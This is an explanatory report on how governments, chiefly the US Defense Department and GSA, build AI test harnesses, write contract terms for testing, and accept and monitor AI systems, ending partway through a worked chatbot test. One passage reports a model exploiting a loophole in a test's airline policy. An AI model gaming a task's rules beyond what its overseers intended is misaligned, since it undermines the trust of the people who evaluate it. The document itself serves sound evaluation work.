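# Test and evaluation harnesses for AI systems in government and defence procurement

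## What is a test and evaluation harness, and why does a government buying AI need one?

A test and evaluation harness is the software and procedure that runs tests on a system under controlled conditions and scores the results. For an AI system, the harness feeds in inputs (photographs, questions or whole tasks), records the outputs, scores them and reports the scores. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, defines an evaluation harness in nearly the same way, as the infrastructure that runs evaluations from end to end.

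Governments want their own harnesses mainly because they cannot easily check the test results of the companies that sell them AI. Two vendors may give a ministry accuracy figures based on different data and scoring rules, and the ministry cannot tell from those figures which product is better. With its own harness, it can run both products through the same tests.

### The ordinary software harness

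Programmers have used test harnesses for decades. A payroll program, for example, might have a function that calculates the tax on a salary. The tester lists salaries and the tax the law prescribes for each. The harness calls the function with each salary, captures the result and compares it with the tax on the list, counting any mismatch as a failure. Programmers run the whole list again after every change to the code (a regression test), which takes seconds.

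This works because payroll software is easy to test. The function returns the same tax for the same salary every time, and somebody can write down the right answer in advance. The rules are in the code, so a tester can read them, pick salaries just above and just below each tax threshold, and measure what share of the lines the tests run. The program also changes only when a programmer edits it.

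*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a system that finds people and vehicles in drone video. Funding for the paper came from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that Congress created inside the US Department of Defense (DoD) to oversee operational testing independently. In the system, a detection model draws a box round each object in a frame and labels it. A second program follows each box from frame to frame, and a third converts the positions into map grid coordinates. Suppose a government wants to buy the version that finds vehicles.

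### Why the ordinary harness is not enough for AI

The developers showed the model many labelled images and adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its boxes matched the labels. Nobody wrote a rule for what a truck looks like, so a tester has no specification to read and no thresholds to test from either side. Counting the lines of code that the tests run does not help much either, because the model runs nearly the same lines on a photograph of an empty field as on one of a convoy. Seif and colleagues conclude that the usual measures of whether software has been tested enough do not carry over to machine learning. They add that the fault behind a wrong answer may lie in the data, the learning program or the underlying software library as well as in the model. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023),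 written for the US Air Force, calls it "a certainty" that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

Another difference is randomness, which can affect both training and use. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two training runs on the same images produce somewhat different models. Once trained, a vehicle detector will normally draw the same boxes on the same frame each time, but a language model often gives different answers to the same question, and an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic therefore recommends several attempts at each task. The result then depends heavily on whether the tester requires every attempt to succeed or only one. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts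 has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³) and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three (1 − 0.25³). The 98% figure may be acceptable for an office whose staff can check the output and try again, but a service that answers the public's questions about benefits needs to consider the 42% figure.

The harness also needs an answer key, which software testers call a test oracle. People can make one for the vehicle detector by drawing the correct boxes on thousands of frames, although somebody has to decide whether a truck half under a tree counts. No complete key can exist for a summary of an intelligence report, because many different summaries would be good. The tester needs another grader, such as a program that checks particular facts, a human expert, or a second language model with a marking scheme. Programs tend to reject good answers in an unexpected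 form, experts are slow and expensive, and model graders vary between runs and need checking against human judgment.

An answer key can be wrong even when it looks complete. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's writers had foreseen. A pass or fail mark also does not settle whether a government agency wants an assistant that finds loopholes in policy.

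The last difference is that changes made after the sale have less predictable effects on an AI model than on ordinary software. A programmer who edits one function can usually say which others the edit affects, but retraining a model on winter images may alter how it handles summer ones. Sometimes the whole model is replaced, as in the fast-tracked migration described in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Test results for the old model are no evidence about its replacement. Results also become outdated when the model stays the same, because the conditions around it change. For this reason, NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats evaluation results as time-bound.

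### Testing, evaluation and the neighbouring terms

Testing collects data on how a system behaves, and evaluation judges what the data mean for a decision. Running 5,000 drone frames through the detector and counting the vehicles it misses is testing, while deciding whether it misses few enough to watch a supply road is evaluation. The Air Force has long made this distinction, according to the National Academies. NIST defines the terms slightly differently, treating evaluation as the general term and testing as one method of doing it, along with others such as user interviews.

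Test and evaluation are often grouped with verification and validation. Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. The difference matters in a purchase because a vendor can verify a detector against the figures in the contract without knowing where the buyer will fly it. Validation requires that knowledge, so the buyer has to do much of the work. These definitions are not final. NIST asked for comments on the definitions of all four terms when it published a draft evaluation method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026).

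A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is VEDAI, a public collection of aerial photographs in which people have marked the vehicles. Its makers deliberately chose vehicles that take up few pixels. A harness is the system that runs a benchmark, and one harness can run many benchmarks.

The difference between an AI model and an AI-enabled system causes more trouble. The model is the trained component, and the system is that model together with its sensors, software, tools and users. In the drone example, the model may draw a box around a truck perfectly while the mapping step places the truck in the wrong field. A test of the model alone would record a success. Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* that their harness design did not separate the model from the system for language models,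 and they recommend doing so in future work. With agents, the word "harness" also has a second meaning, because developers call the software that gives a model its tools an "agent harness". A tester who scores an agent scores that software and the model together.

How much the distinction matters depends on the AI's role. The National Academies committee distinguishes three roles. An AI element, such as a target detector, works inside a larger system. An independent system is one that people operate through a fixed interface. In a "joint cognitive system", a person and a machine share a task that neither could do alone. Testers can examine an element largely in isolation, though they have to allow for the weaknesses of its algorithm. A test of a joint cognitive system has to include the person, such as a pilot who shares the work with the software.

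Military testers also divide testing by stage. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check technical specifications. Operational testing uses typical users, missions and conditions to see whether the system is useful in the field. Aircraft went through developmental testing first, then operational testing. A system that failed operational testing returned to developmental testing, and testing ended once the system reached "full operational capability". The National Academies committee judged that this clear division had worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years but fails for AI, which needs monitoring, retraining and retesting in service. DoD has partly adapted its rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found most of the AI-specific test guidance in supplements to the core rules for buying software.

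### The buyer's position

Inside an AI company, one organisation holds the training data, the model and the test set, but a government purchase splits these between organisations. Seif and colleagues say that many methods from machine-learning research do not suit DoD purchases because different organisations develop and test the AI. The developer produces a lot of evidence while building the model, but it is typically proprietary and the DoD does not get it. The DoD, in turn, may hold mission footage that would make excellent training material, but security rules may prevent it from sharing that footage with the developer.

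NIST describes the same gap outside a military context. The developer knows the model in depth but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it. End users know the application but lack the developer's technical insight, so neither can judge alone whether the product will work where it will be used.

The tester's access to a model determines what kind of test is possible. In white-box testing, the tester knows the system's inner workings, including the weights and the training data. In black-box testing, the tester can only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box testing lies in between. A buyer who uses a commercial model over a network connection can usually do little more than black-box testing. Without the weights, the buyer can record that the model missed a truck but has little way to find out why. The buyer also cannot tell, without the training data, whether the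 model was trained on the test images. Such overlap, known as contamination, inflates the score.

Disclosing a model's training data does not always make the model fully transparent to testers. For vehicle detection, Seif and colleagues used a ready-made detector whose training images are all public, but they still classed it as a grey box because there were too many images for the team to look through.

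A buyer can avoid part of this problem by keeping the test data secret and having the model brought to the data. Freeman and colleagues recommend private test sets to the DoD because, they argue, all public data will probably end up in the training data of language models. NIST launched a similar civilian scheme in July 2026. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), data owners submit unpublished datasets with a task attached, developers submit their models, and NIST supplies common metrics and scoring. The scheme shows that a tester can score a model on data its developer has never seen, but it is voluntary and starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it cannot replace a purchaser's own tests.

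### What a vendor's accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose the vendor of the drone model advertises 95% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, and it can be nearly useless for judging how well a model detects rare objects. If 50 image tiles out of 1,000 contain a vehicle, a program that always answers "no vehicle" is 95% accurate.

Testers therefore prefer two other measures. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real vehicles, and recall is the share of the real vehicles that the model detects. Suppose the test frames contain 100 vehicles, and the model draws 90 boxes, of which 81 are correct. Precision is 81/90, or 90%, and recall is 81/100, or 81%. The F1 score, which Seif and colleagues use for their detector, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 85% here. These measures are more informative than the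 vendor's number, but the buyer still does not know which 19 vehicles the model missed.

Where a detector's errors occur can matter more than how many there are. When Seif and colleagues plotted their detector's errors by position in the picture, most of the missing and incorrect detections lay near the edges of the frame. A drone operator who knew this could compensate by keeping the road in the centre of the view, but a single average would not reveal the pattern. Nor would it show the effect of the camera. The same researchers set up their vehicle scenario with two commercial drones, one with a lower-resolution camera than the other, because image quality is one of the ways a test can differ from the field. If the vendor measured 95% with the better camera and the buyer's fleet carries the worse one, that figure does not describe the system the buyer will use.

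The number is also ambiguous, because it may be either the score on one fixed set of images or a forecast of the score on other images like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates these two meanings for language-model benchmarks. A buyer nearly always wants the forecast, which is less certain because the fixed set is only a sample.

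The figure also covers only the model. An analyst who has to dismiss a false alarm every few seconds may do worse with the detector than without it. The DoD's 2026 call for a harness therefore asks for tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

### Origins of the government harness

The American effort began more to help testers than to help buyers. In October 2023, Alexander presented plans in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) for an "AI T&E Harness" that would bring together data, model training, test tools, reporting and courses. DOT&E hoped to turn research into usable test tools faster, try out policies and metrics, and train its testers. It was concerned that the armed services would field AI before anyone could define and carry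 out adequate tests. A prototype from Virginia Tech followed in September 2024, and Freeman and colleagues found that a harness for simple classifiers was fairly straightforward to build, while one for generative AI needed more research. (Freeman and Alexander are also among Seif's co-authors, so much of the early public thinking comes from one small group.) By March 2026 the emphasis had moved to buying. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reported that the DoD and the intelligence agencies had asked industry for a shared harness, with government-specific benchmarks, that could assess any vendor's AI across many programmes. The request came early, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was still describing consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning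 to emerge" in a call for comments that ran to the end of that month.

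## Where does testing enter a government purchase of AI?

A government purchase usually starts with a statement of what the buyer needs, followed by a call for bids, a choice between bidders, a contract, acceptance of the product and use in the field. Testing bears on every step, but the buyer has to secure most of what it needs for testing before the first test. A ministry that reaches acceptance with no contractual right to the model, or no footage of its own to test on, has little bargaining power left to get either.

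For the vehicle detector in drone video, the steps look roughly like this:

| Step | What the buyer tests or settles | Who does it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Whether anyone could test the stated need | Programme office and government testers | What to ask vendors for |
| Call for bids | The measures, test rules and access that bidders must accept | Contracting staff, with advice from testers | Which vendors bid |
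| Comparison | Each bidder's detector on the same unseen frames | The buyer's test team, if it has a harness | Who wins |
| Contract | Access to the model, control of test data, notice of changes | Contracting officer | Which later tests are possible |
| Acceptance | The detector, then the whole system with its operators | Developmental testers, then an operational test agency | Whether to field the system |
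| Fielding | Performance in use, and each new version | Programme office, testers and users | Whether to keep, update, roll back or suspend it |

In practice the steps overlap. DoD software programmes take delivery in increments, so a team may be accepting one version while planning tests for the next.

### Which rules apply to which purchase

The vehicle detector and an office chatbot fall under different American rules, partly because the rules single out particular kinds of AI.

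The main document for operational testing in defence is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024. It applies across the DoD, whichever acquisition route a programme follows, and also covers live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and, for a weapon, how well it destroys its target. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the vehicle detector did. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but DOT&E, which issued it, plans to update it when test procedures for those techniques mature. The exclusion is a little inconsistent, since the manual also includes instructions for testers to plan for "hallucinations", a fault mostly associated with generative models.

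Developmental testers have guidance but no binding manual. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes itself as consensus guidance for government test teams. It excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, because ordinary software testing already works for them, and leaves generative AI to later releases. The department's undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that formally approved policy "is not yet available" and refers testers to the guidebook in the meantime.

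The DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which issues AI testing guidance and tools, adds four frameworks. CDAO (2024) announced them in May 2024 as a first step towards more detailed guidance:

- **Model:** the data and algorithms, including bias, resilience and drift. For the drone system, testers would ask whether the detector finds trucks in the frames.
- **Systems integration:** whether the AI works reliably and securely with the equipment around it. Here the question is whether a detected truck appears at the right place on the map.
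- **Human-systems integration:** users' trust, mental workload and understanding of the AI. An analyst might accept every box without looking, or ignore them all.
- **Operational:** effectiveness, suitability and survivability in realistic use, such as whether a unit with the system watches a road better.

It is not entirely clear whether these documents are all still current in late 2026. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, by Daniel Lugo and James Davis of Purdue University, lists the policies and guidance that, as of November 2025, a DoD software programme may have to use. The list includes the CDAO testing documents, which is reasonable evidence that they were still current then. It omits the manual and the guidebook, but it centres on the rules for buying software, so their absence does not mean that the DoD had withdrawn them.

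Civilian agencies follow M-25-22, an April 2025 memo on buying AI from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, has also had a contract clause since October 19, 2026. The first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March, covered AI in general and met strong objections from industry. GSA published a narrower second draft in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3.

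The final version includes changes that industry groups had asked for, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). It is a "class deviation", which means it operates as policy before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it at once and add it to existing contracts at their discretion, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It applies to purchases of language models, chatbots, agents and similar products that handle government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026).

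Some purchases fall outside these rules. For example, the operational testing manual does not cover a chatbot bought by a military office, and the GSA clause does not cover a vehicle detector bought by a civilian agency.

### Stating a requirement that someone can test

Suppose the drone programme asks for a detector that "finds all vehicles in all weather". No vendor could meet that requirement, and testers couldn't verify it if one did. A better requirement might ask for 90% recall on trucks in daylight and light rain, with no more than one false alarm a minute. Testers could check this in principle, but the programme would still need footage of trucks in light rain, people to label it, and time to run the tests.

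For this reason, the DoD guidebook gives testers a part in writing the requirement. Testers have long helped to ensure that requirements are testable, and for AI the guidebook extends their job to confirming that a workable test programme is possible. It recommends involving them during research and prototyping, before a formal programme exists. They should also help to shape the concept of employment, the plan for how people will use the system, because a weakness in the model may require operators to work differently.

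This advice is needed because test results for AI do not extend easily to untested conditions. If an aircraft flies safely at 300 and 400 knots, engineers have good physical reasons to expect it to fly safely at 350. According to the DoD's developmental testing page, machine learning has no comparable underlying theory, and small changes in the input can cause erratic changes in the output. A detector that works at noon and at dusk may fail in mid-afternoon. The requirement therefore has to name the conditions that matter, because testers cannot test every condition or calculate the results for those they skip.

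Under the DoD manual, a test team that includes AI experts must contribute to the requirements, the request for proposals and the contract. The programme's test strategy, which the team drafts at this stage, must include:

- a model card, a short document on what the model can do, where it falls short and how it scored
- a data card, which describes where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it
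- measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, with an explanation of how the programme will adapt them to the mission
- a process for building and maintaining the test data
- a plan for monitoring the system and spotting changes that may call for new tests.

How much testing the strategy demands depends on an assessment of the risk to the mission.

### Whether the DoD's guidance is usable

A programme office can be unsure what to write in its plan even when a rule exists. Lugo and Davis tried to measure this in June 2026. Following real programmes would have taken years and required internal documents, so they invented two programmes and traced each through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the DoD's main route for buying software.

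The first programme, "Targeting AI", combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and it has to run near the front with unreliable communications. The second, a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights, served as a control. If the guidance had been just as vague for the flight planner, the problem would have been with the software rules in general.

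The study examined guidance in five areas of planning: data and data rights, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. It rated guidance "Explicit" if it contained a direct mandate, an assigned role, a trigger for a decision or specific required content, "Partial" if it was relevant but too general for programmes to apply consistently, and "Absent" if there was no meaningful guidance. For Targeting AI, testing was rated Explicit and the other four areas Partial. For the flight planner, the guidance was generally sufficient in all five.

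The core rules call for a test strategy and automated, repeatable tests, but they give less guidance on setting a pass mark for a system whose answers vary. That guidance is in the CDAO documents. An office that does not know about them may write a test plan suited to ordinary software, where each input has one correct output.

The Partial ratings also affect testing, because later tests depend on what the programme collected earlier. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to record where training data came from, how good its labels are, or which version of the data produced which model. A programme could field its first detector successfully and then lack the records to retrain it or work out why it failed. They also warn that an office may treat a new model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs. They propose a dedicated AI route within the software pathway, with a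 required data annex and written triggers for retraining, rollback and renewed approval.

These ratings should carry only moderate weight. The author with experience of defence acquisition assigned them all alone, so the study can't show whether a second reader would agree. The study also rates documents, not the conduct of programme offices. The omission of DoD Manual 5000.101 from the list of policies probably matters too. The manual requires documentation of data quality and preparation, and requires programmes to set criteria for new operational tests after fielding. Both requirements are close to what the study found missing, so including the manual might have somewhat improved the ratings for data and maintenance.

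### Comparing the bidders

The rules are least developed for choosing among competing bids, the step where a harness would help most. The DoD manual sets out how to judge whether a system is effective and suitable for its mission, but it has no procedure for ranking bids. GSA's clause binds only the company that holds the contract, so an agency cannot use it to impose requirements on companies bidding for their first one.

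A buyer can use the call for bids to fill this gap. For the drone detector, the call could state the measures and their weights, specify the computer on which the detector must run, and supply a few dozen sample frames so that bidders can check the file format. It could also require every bidder to submit a working detector. The test team would then run all the detectors on the same unseen frames and score them the same way. Publishing the scoring rules helps vendors build what the buyer wants. The test frames would stay private so that vendors can't train on them.

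The shared harness that the DoD and the intelligence agencies requested in March 2026 would support this step. Without one, an evaluation panel has to rely on the vendors' own figures.

GSA's purchasing schedules may let civilian agencies test some AI systems before ordering them. Vendors on a schedule already hold a contract with GSA when agencies place orders. Wiley reports that GSA intended to add the clause to its main schedule in an update planned for November 6, 2026. An agency choosing between two chatbots on the schedule might then be able to benchmark both first. However, the March draft allowed assessments of a system "as deployed and configured for government users", and a vendor with no government orders may have no such system to test.

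### Access to the model

The contract decides whether later testing can be white-box or only black-box. The DoD manual aims for the fullest access. It directs test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that would give them:

- the training and validation data
- the models themselves, including their architecture and trained weights
- the training method, including settings such as the learning rate
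- the developer's computing environment and its records of versions
- safety documents, software emulations and descriptions of the interfaces.

Testers should have detailed enough access to evaluate the developer's own performance results. A tester who has the weights can also run the detector in a government laboratory with no connection to the vendor.

GSA sought much less in its drafts. The March draft gave the government the right to run automated assessments at any time with its own benchmarks, and required the vendor to supply the necessary tools and interfaces. This is black-box access, and its practical advantage is that the government tests the production system. A chatbot's answers depend on its hidden instructions, filters and document sources as well as the model, so a separate demonstration version could behave differently from the one staff use.

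Companies objected to what they might have to reveal. The June draft stated that a vendor need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency buying a commercial chatbot may be able to do without this information, since few agencies could learn much from the weights of a large language model. Going without it would be harder to accept for a targeting system, because investigators would want to trace a failure to its cause.

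The final clause keeps the right to run assessments. Will quotes it as covering "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and other factors the government may choose. The allowance for other factors is probably the most useful part for a buyer, because it leaves room to test whether the chatbot does the agency's work well. Wiley reports that the clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor could not use its standard terms to block a test that the clause allows.

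### Rights over test data and results

Testing a vendor's model over a network connection exposes the test questions to the vendor. When an agency sends 2,000 benefits questions to a vendor's chatbot, they all pass through the vendor's computers, and the vendor could store them and train its next model on them.

GSA's March draft dealt with this by defining benchmarks, test data and test methods as "Government Data", which vendors could not use to train or improve any model. The draft also restricted review of the data by the vendor's staff and required its deletion at the end of the contract. The government did not have to reveal its benchmarks, but it could share results to help a vendor fix problems. The chatbot's recorded answers also belonged to the government, so an agency could keep them and score them again later with a better marking scheme. The definition did not cover processing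 times or counts of tokens (the units of text by which vendors often charge), so an agency that wants to compare speed and cost would do well to have its harness record them.

Keeping test questions secret can conflict with fairness to the vendor. Under the June draft, a vendor whose model broke the clause's principles on bias and truthfulness would receive written notice and a chance to correct the fault before it became liable for the cost of shutting the system down. Crowell adds that the government would have to disclose enough for the vendor to understand the decision. An agency could do this by describing the kind of failure or by handing over a few of the failed questions. It would have to replace any questions it handed over, since the vendor could tune the model to them.

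### Notice of changes

The contract also has to ensure that the agency learns of a new version and can test it in time. GSA's March draft asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to offer a successor model alongside the current one before withdrawing the older one. The overlap was 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That would give an agency with a working harness time to run both models through the same questions and look for answers that had become worse, but probably not an agency that had to write its questions first.

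The draft also required the vendor to report, within seven days of identifying it, any change that materially increased bias, weakened safety limits or made outputs less truthful. The report had to describe the vendor's own evaluation and any new limitations. Will confirms that a seven-day notice remains in the final clause. The public evidence for the overlap period is weaker. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a personal blog post, describes the clause as combining notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer.

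The seven-day notice would be poor protection without the overlap. In the March wording, the seven days began when the vendor identified the change, so the altered chatbot might already have been answering the public for weeks. The vendor also judges whether a change is material and whether it makes the system worse, so a new version that is better on average but worse at the kind of benefits question an agency handles most might never trigger a notice.

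Negotiations over individual orders could also weaken these terms. For a particular order, the March draft let an agency and a vendor revise the overlap period and the ban on training with government data, but not the right to run benchmarks.

### Acceptance

Acceptance testing has to show that the product works for the buyer, using data that the vendor has not seen. The DoD manual separates four sets of data for this purpose. The developer trains the model on the training set and adjusts its settings with the validation set. The developer and the government testers share a third set, called the test set, to measure the finished model and compare results. The fourth, the independent test set, may not contain any item from the other three, and the developer never receives it.

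The shared set and the independent set serve different purposes. If the government's score on the shared frames differs from the vendor's, something is probably wrong with the software or the scoring, because the images are the same. If a detector scores 90% on the shared frames and 70% on the independent ones, it has probably learned features of the vendor's footage that do not carry over to the buyer's. The manual requires the independent set to represent operations, include conditions unlike those in training, and allow for erroneous inputs. The set may contain synthetic data and should grow over time.

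The programme manager and the testers jointly appoint a "trusted agent". This agent and the operational test agency, the military organisation that runs operational tests, choose the independent data together and must hold it back for independent testing. Programmes on DOT&E's oversight list need its approval for any departure from the manual. The DoD has since cut DOT&E's staff.

Testing then moves from the model to the complete system. Developers often compress a model to fit the small computer on a drone, and the manual tells testers to consider how this affects performance. Testers must also evaluate the people and the AI together, including whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Live fire testing has to include attacks on the AI itself. Testers must also judge whether their tests were adequate, for example by measuring how much the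 test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the conditions of use.

The resulting reports address whether the system is effective, suitable, survivable and, for a weapon, lethal. The programme's decision authority uses them in deciding whether to field the system. The manual sets no general pass mark, so 81% recall might be enough for a detector that helps analysts search old footage but far too low for one that warns a convoy.

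Civilian buyers have less guidance. GSA's March draft contained no acceptance test and left each agency to decide what to measure and what score to accept. According to Lugo and Davis, M-25-22 recommends that agencies use test data that they control and that represent the conditions of deployment. For the benefits chatbot, that would mean real questions from the public, with personal details removed and answers checked by experienced caseworkers.

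### Fielding

Testing continues once the system is in service. Under the DoD manual, the programme manager must set criteria for when new operational tests are due. Test organisations must enable timely detection of data drift, and they support monitoring that lets operators disengage the system or return to an earlier version. For civilian agencies, M-25-22 supports contract terms on continued testing, rollback, and performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. However, Lugo and Davis note that the memo gives no baseline for recognising shifts in the data and no threshold for retraining.

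Testing a system in service is useful only if the buyer can act on the results. Will reports that GSA's June draft let an agency suspend a model until the vendor had dealt satisfactorily with performance problems, and that the final clause is broader and allows suspension at any time. An agency that finds a sudden rise in wrong answers can therefore stop using the chatbot before establishing the cause. If the agency ends the contract for cause, the final clause caps the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected order, so the agency may have to pay part of the cost of removing a failed system.

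### Government access before release

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, also created a way to test some models before any agency buys them. It gave US agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach it. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to strengthen cybersecurity. The order describes the framework as voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

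These tests measure whether a model could be dangerous or valuable in cyber operations, which is a different question from whether an agency should buy it. A high score is little evidence that the model can summarise a case file accurately. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, but it has no provision for passing them to contracting officers. It also calls for wider access to covered models for agencies that need them for cyber defence. Those agencies would benefit from seeing the test results, if their staff had the clearance.

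Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticises the process because the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI developers for money. This would take extra time and resources, but Liu considers that manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. The centres also already work for the agencies that run the benchmarking, which makes them quicker to engage but less independent of government than of industry.

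## How is a harness built, and what happens in one test run?

Most harnesses have the same six parts, whether they test a chatbot or a vehicle detector:

- The model interface sends inputs to the system under test and collects its outputs.
- The test data hold the inputs, usually with the right answers.
- The execution engine works through the data, decides how many attempts each item gets, and tries again when a connection drops.
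- The scorer compares each output with the right answer, or applies some other marking rule.
- The report turns the scores into figures that a buyer can use.
- The log keeps every input, output and score, along with the versions and settings that produced them.

The execution engine connects the other parts of the harness. For each item, it passes the question to the model interface, waits for the output, and sends that output and the right answer to the scorer. The right answer must never reach the model, because the model could then repeat it and score well without being able to answer the question. Keeping the parts separate also saves work. When a second vendor bids, the agency writes a new model interface and reuses the test data and scorer unchanged.

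### Virginia Tech's design

The Virginia Tech prototype of September 2024 came with a more general design, which DOT&E had sponsored. In it, Freeman and colleagues connect a trained model, a test dataset and test software. Users supply the model and the data. The harness has common measures built in, such as the share of wrong classifications, and users can add their own test software. They can hand over the model or let the harness call it through an API (application programming interface), a connection through which one program sends requests to another. With an API, a vendor could take part without revealing the model's weights or architecture.

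The design sets seven requirements. The harness must:

1. exchange data over a network with programs in common programming languages
2. read common file formats and databases
3. store data, split them into subsets and draw samples
4. send a model one record and receive its output
5. calculate common measures for classification and for regression (predicting a number)
6. work with the user's own test software, if its inputs and outputs have a fixed structure
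7. offer a dashboard for controlling tests and showing results.

None of the seven calls for a log of model versions and settings. This is surprising in a tool for government testers, who may have to defend a result months later.

The prototype is much smaller than the design. It is a Python program that loads a trained model and a dataset in the format of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and passes the correct and predicted labels to a scoring function. This covers the core of the second, fourth and fifth requirements for one type of model. The team expected it would be easy to extend to other types.

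### MYSTIC DEPOT

The shared harness that the DoD and the intelligence agencies requested in March 2026 is a far larger project, called MYSTIC DEPOT. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the DoD office that buys commercial technology, runs it with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to DefenseScoop, the architecture they want has five main layers:

- a model interface
- an execution engine
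- a measurement and scoring system
- an output and reporting layer
- a monitoring and analytics layer that automatically takes in new models and evaluates them.

The first four layers match parts of the Virginia Tech design fairly closely. The fifth, the monitoring layer, is new and reflects how often vendors now release models. An agency that tested a chatbot in March may face two newer versions by autumn, and the monitoring layer is meant to test each one without a new project.

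The same harness has to run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped networks, which have no physical connection to outside ones. Air-gapped networks are the hardest to build for. A harness there can't call a vendor's public API, download a public benchmark or send answers to a commercial model for marking, so somebody has to bring in the model weights, the test data, the grading model and every software library. Freeman and colleagues expected a language-model harness to download public datasets from hosting sites such as Hugging Face. A harness built that way would need considerable changes before it could work on a top secret network.

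DIU's solicitation also asks for a "pluggable" harness architecture that can test any contractor's AI, with "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", according to Peck, a Defense News correspondent. Impartiality is hard to achieve because every model receives the same written instructions, and one vendor's model may respond to them better than another's. The harness must also simulate failing networks and launch automated attacks.

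The request also requires vendors to propose a benchmarking method that identifies the capabilities a mission needs, breaks them into measurable tasks and sets the scoring criteria. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that the baselines should come from open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is probably useful because an agency can keep a copy of an open model and run it again years later. If its score on the same questions changes, the harness has changed.

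No award under MYSTIC DEPOT had become public by early December 2026, although DIU may have made one without announcing it. The request came out on March 11, and vendors had until March 24 to respond. The short deadline fits DIU's process. DIU describes such a request as a broader problem statement than a traditional solicitation, and vendors start with a short brief and write a full proposal only if they get through a pitch. For now, the five layers describe what the government wants, and nobody outside it can say how well they work.

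### One run with a language model

Freeman and colleagues set out five steps for testing a language model: install the software, load the model, load the data, write the prompt and assess the answers. For a run to be usable, the tester must also repeat the test and keep a log. Suppose an agency wants to test a chatbot that answers questions about a heating grant. The agency, the chatbot and the question below are invented.

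**Loading the model.** The tester installs the software libraries and saves the API key (the password that identifies the agency to the vendor) in a separate settings file to keep it out of shared code. The harness then connects to the product, HelpDesk 3.2, and sends a trivial question to test the connection.

**Loading a test item.** The test data are a spreadsheet of 400 questions, and the harness reads row 212. The question is: "My decision letter is dated 3 March. What is the last day I can appeal?" The right answer is 2 April, because the agency's rules allow 30 days from the date of the letter. The row also contains metadata: the topic (appeals), the skill required (date arithmetic) and the rule the answer depends on (paragraph 14).

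A prompt for a language model commonly consists of messages in three roles. The system message contains standing instructions, the user message contains the question, and assistant messages can show examples of good answers. Here the system message tells the model to answer only from the agency's rules and includes paragraph 14. The tester could add a worked example about a different letter (few-shot prompting) or ask the model to reason in steps (chain-of-thought prompting). A prompt with neither is called zero-shot.

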